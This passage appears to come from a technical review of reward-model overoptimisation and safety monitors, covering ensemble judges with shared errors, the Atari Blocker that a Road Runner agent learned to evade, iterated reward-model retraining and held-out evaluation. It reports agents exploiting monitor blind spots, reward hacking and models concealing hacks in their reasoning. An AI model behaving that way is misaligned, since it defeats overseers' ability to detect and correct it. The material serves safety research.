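$$\text{gain in true reward}\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of labelled comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond $K\approx\ln(pM)$, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks making the result worse. To make use of one more unit of KL divergence, a developer needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

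Aouad and colleagues tested their prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. When the labels had no noise, the predicted growth with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak reward. That growth is slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. They leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to later work, and their derivation assumes that true rewards are normally distributed.

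### What ensembles and uncertainty penalties leave unsolved

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained several reward models in the hope that they would make different mistakes. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine their scores: use the average, use the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. If three models rate an answer at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.60, the lowest score is 0.10, and the average minus the variance is 0.47. The 2026 paper argues for a single model that predicts a whole distribution of rewards, from which a cautious score can be computed directly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also needs no ensemble. It lowers the reward for answers whose internal features differ from those of ordinary answers, since the reward model is less certain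 about them.

Ensembles can't remove errors that their members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, quantify this for $J$ judges whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the averaged error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

With $\rho=0.5$, five judges reduce the variance to 60% of that of a single judge, and no number of judges can reduce it below 50%. If the errors have light tails, the expected overstatement of the best of $K$ candidates, apart from any constant offset shared by all candidates, is at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, where $v$ is this variance. For 100 candidates and $\sigma=1$, that limit is 3.0 with one judge, 2.4 with five and 2.1 with infinitely many.

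As with Wu and colleagues' safety critics, disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can identify these errors from the judges' scores without an outside measurement or further assumptions. An uncertainty penalty based on disagreement therefore misses the shared errors, which averaging doesn't remove either. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier studies that found the same problem in practice.

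### A learned blocker that failed in one game

All these studies optimised text against a score. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play Atari video games under a monitor that blocked some of its actions. For the first 4.5 hours the monitor was a person, who replaced every action that would cause a "catastrophe" with a safe one. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker's threshold low, accepting false alarms to avoid misses. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action.

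In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe and the agent still learned to play well. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked for agents with other designs, including one previously rewarded for causing catastrophes. Optimising an agent against a monitor does no harm if the monitor has no errors to exploit. The forbidden zone in Pong was a simple area at the bottom of the screen, and the Blocker had apparently learned it perfectly.

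In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The game's scoring rewards a well-timed death on the first level, because the player then repeats an easy section instead of starting a harder one. The Blocker had learned to prevent the usual kind of well-timed death, but the agent found another kind through random exploration. This kind looked unlike the Blocker's training images, and the agent earned more points from it and repeated it.

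Saunders and colleagues later found labelling mistakes in the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. So label errors seem to have caused much of the failure, though the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the unfamiliar images. Even at 0.0001 per frame, another 16 million frames would include about 1,600 deaths.

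A test that ended after 10 million frames would have missed the problem. A builder therefore has to keep measuring real violations for as long as the agent is training.

### Freezing or retraining the monitor

Freezing the monitor keeps its test results and threshold meaningful for the behaviour the tests covered, but gives the agent unlimited time to come across the monitor's errors. *hacktrace* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a feedback loop, since training changes the behaviour the monitor has to detect. Retraining the monitor on the agent's new behaviour corrects some of the errors the agent has found.

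Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much retraining the reward model helps. In each of four rounds, they retrained it with new comparisons of the latest agent's answers, then trained the agent against it again. A larger reward model supplied the true preferences. Overoptimisation shrank each round, but for most methods it shrank little after the third, and every method still showed some after the fourth. This roughly fits a prediction by Gao and colleagues that the benefit of $k$ rounds grows with $\ln k$. They also predicted that retraining would not reduce the part of the error that comes from noise.

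Training the reward model on data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the agent from its original version each round was the most robust choice, because agents that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

Data for a safety monitor are harder to get. In the Pong experiment, a person labelled 120 attempted catastrophes in about four hours, when the untrained agent attempted one in every 166 observations. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted about one in every 100,000 observations, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. Builders should therefore keep dangerous examples from early versions of the agent. The selective-labels problem also recurs with each round, and every retrained monitor needs a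 new test and a new threshold.

### Letting the agent learn from interventions

The penalties in *Trial without Error* and SAILR both train the agent to avoid actions that trigger the monitor. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes related methods for robots. One treats the start of a human intervention as a negative reward, and another stores the human's corrections as training examples. The agent can copy a better action from a correction, but it can only learn from a penalty which actions trigger the monitor.

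The penalty's size involves a trade-off. When Wong and colleagues used small or infrequent penalties, the model still learned to hack the reward. Fewer runs tended to end in hacking when the monitor's score made up a larger share of the total reward (a correlation of −0.65). But a large share also means that training mainly rewards a low monitor score, whether or not the behaviour has improved. With the strongest penalty, 40% of runs ended with the model giving almost only wrong answers.

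The alternative is to drop flagged answers from the training data, which hides the interventions. For monitors that read the model's internal activations, this stopped training from shifting those activations in ways that lowered the monitor's score. The model could still exploit errors the monitor had from the start, because the hacks the monitor missed stayed in the data and kept their full reward. For monitors that were language models reading the text, dropping flagged answers brought no benefit.

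Wong and colleagues also found that more capable judges kept more of their accuracy during training, although all the judges had scored about the same beforehand. Agents hacked less often on easier tasks, since an agent that can earn the reward honestly gains less from a loophole. Without any monitor, 60% of runs on the easiest set of problems ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the hardest.

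An agent that never learns from interventions will keep proposing dangerous actions, so the monitor has to stay. Penalising the agent does not guarantee that the monitor can be removed. After mastering Pong, the penalised agent still attempted about one catastrophe per 100 games. The attempts stopped only when Saunders and colleagues turned off both further learning and random choices, which suggests that continued training made the agent forget the penalty. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* suggests lifting a shield gradually as the agent's own policy becomes safe. This requires measuring how safe the agent is without the shield, preferably in a simulator.

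### Keeping a separate estimate for evaluation

A developer can't tell whether training made the agent safer from the score it was trained against. The developer therefore needs a second estimate that isn't used in training, and shouldn't use it to choose between versions of the agent either. If a developer compares 20 equally safe versions and releases the one that scores best on the second estimate, that score will overstate the version's safety by about 1.9 standard deviations of the estimate's error, on average.

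A second model often shares some of the first model's errors. Wong and colleagues trained the language model against one judge, whose accuracy then fell by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three other judges that had played no part in the training fell by 30%, 33% and 34%. (These figures come from three runs and have wide margins of error.) If a developer had used one of these three judges for evaluation, it would have missed many of the same hacks. A widening gap between the two models' estimates is good evidence of overoptimisation, but estimates that agree may share the same error.

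Evidence that a builder wants for evaluation can also lose its value if it enters training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During that run, the share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measurements that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a held-out judge. A single measurement's noise looks the same as an error that all the judges share. For a coding agent, the exact check could test whether the user's files still exist after the run and whether a password has left the machine. Human reviewers could judge a random sample of the same runs.
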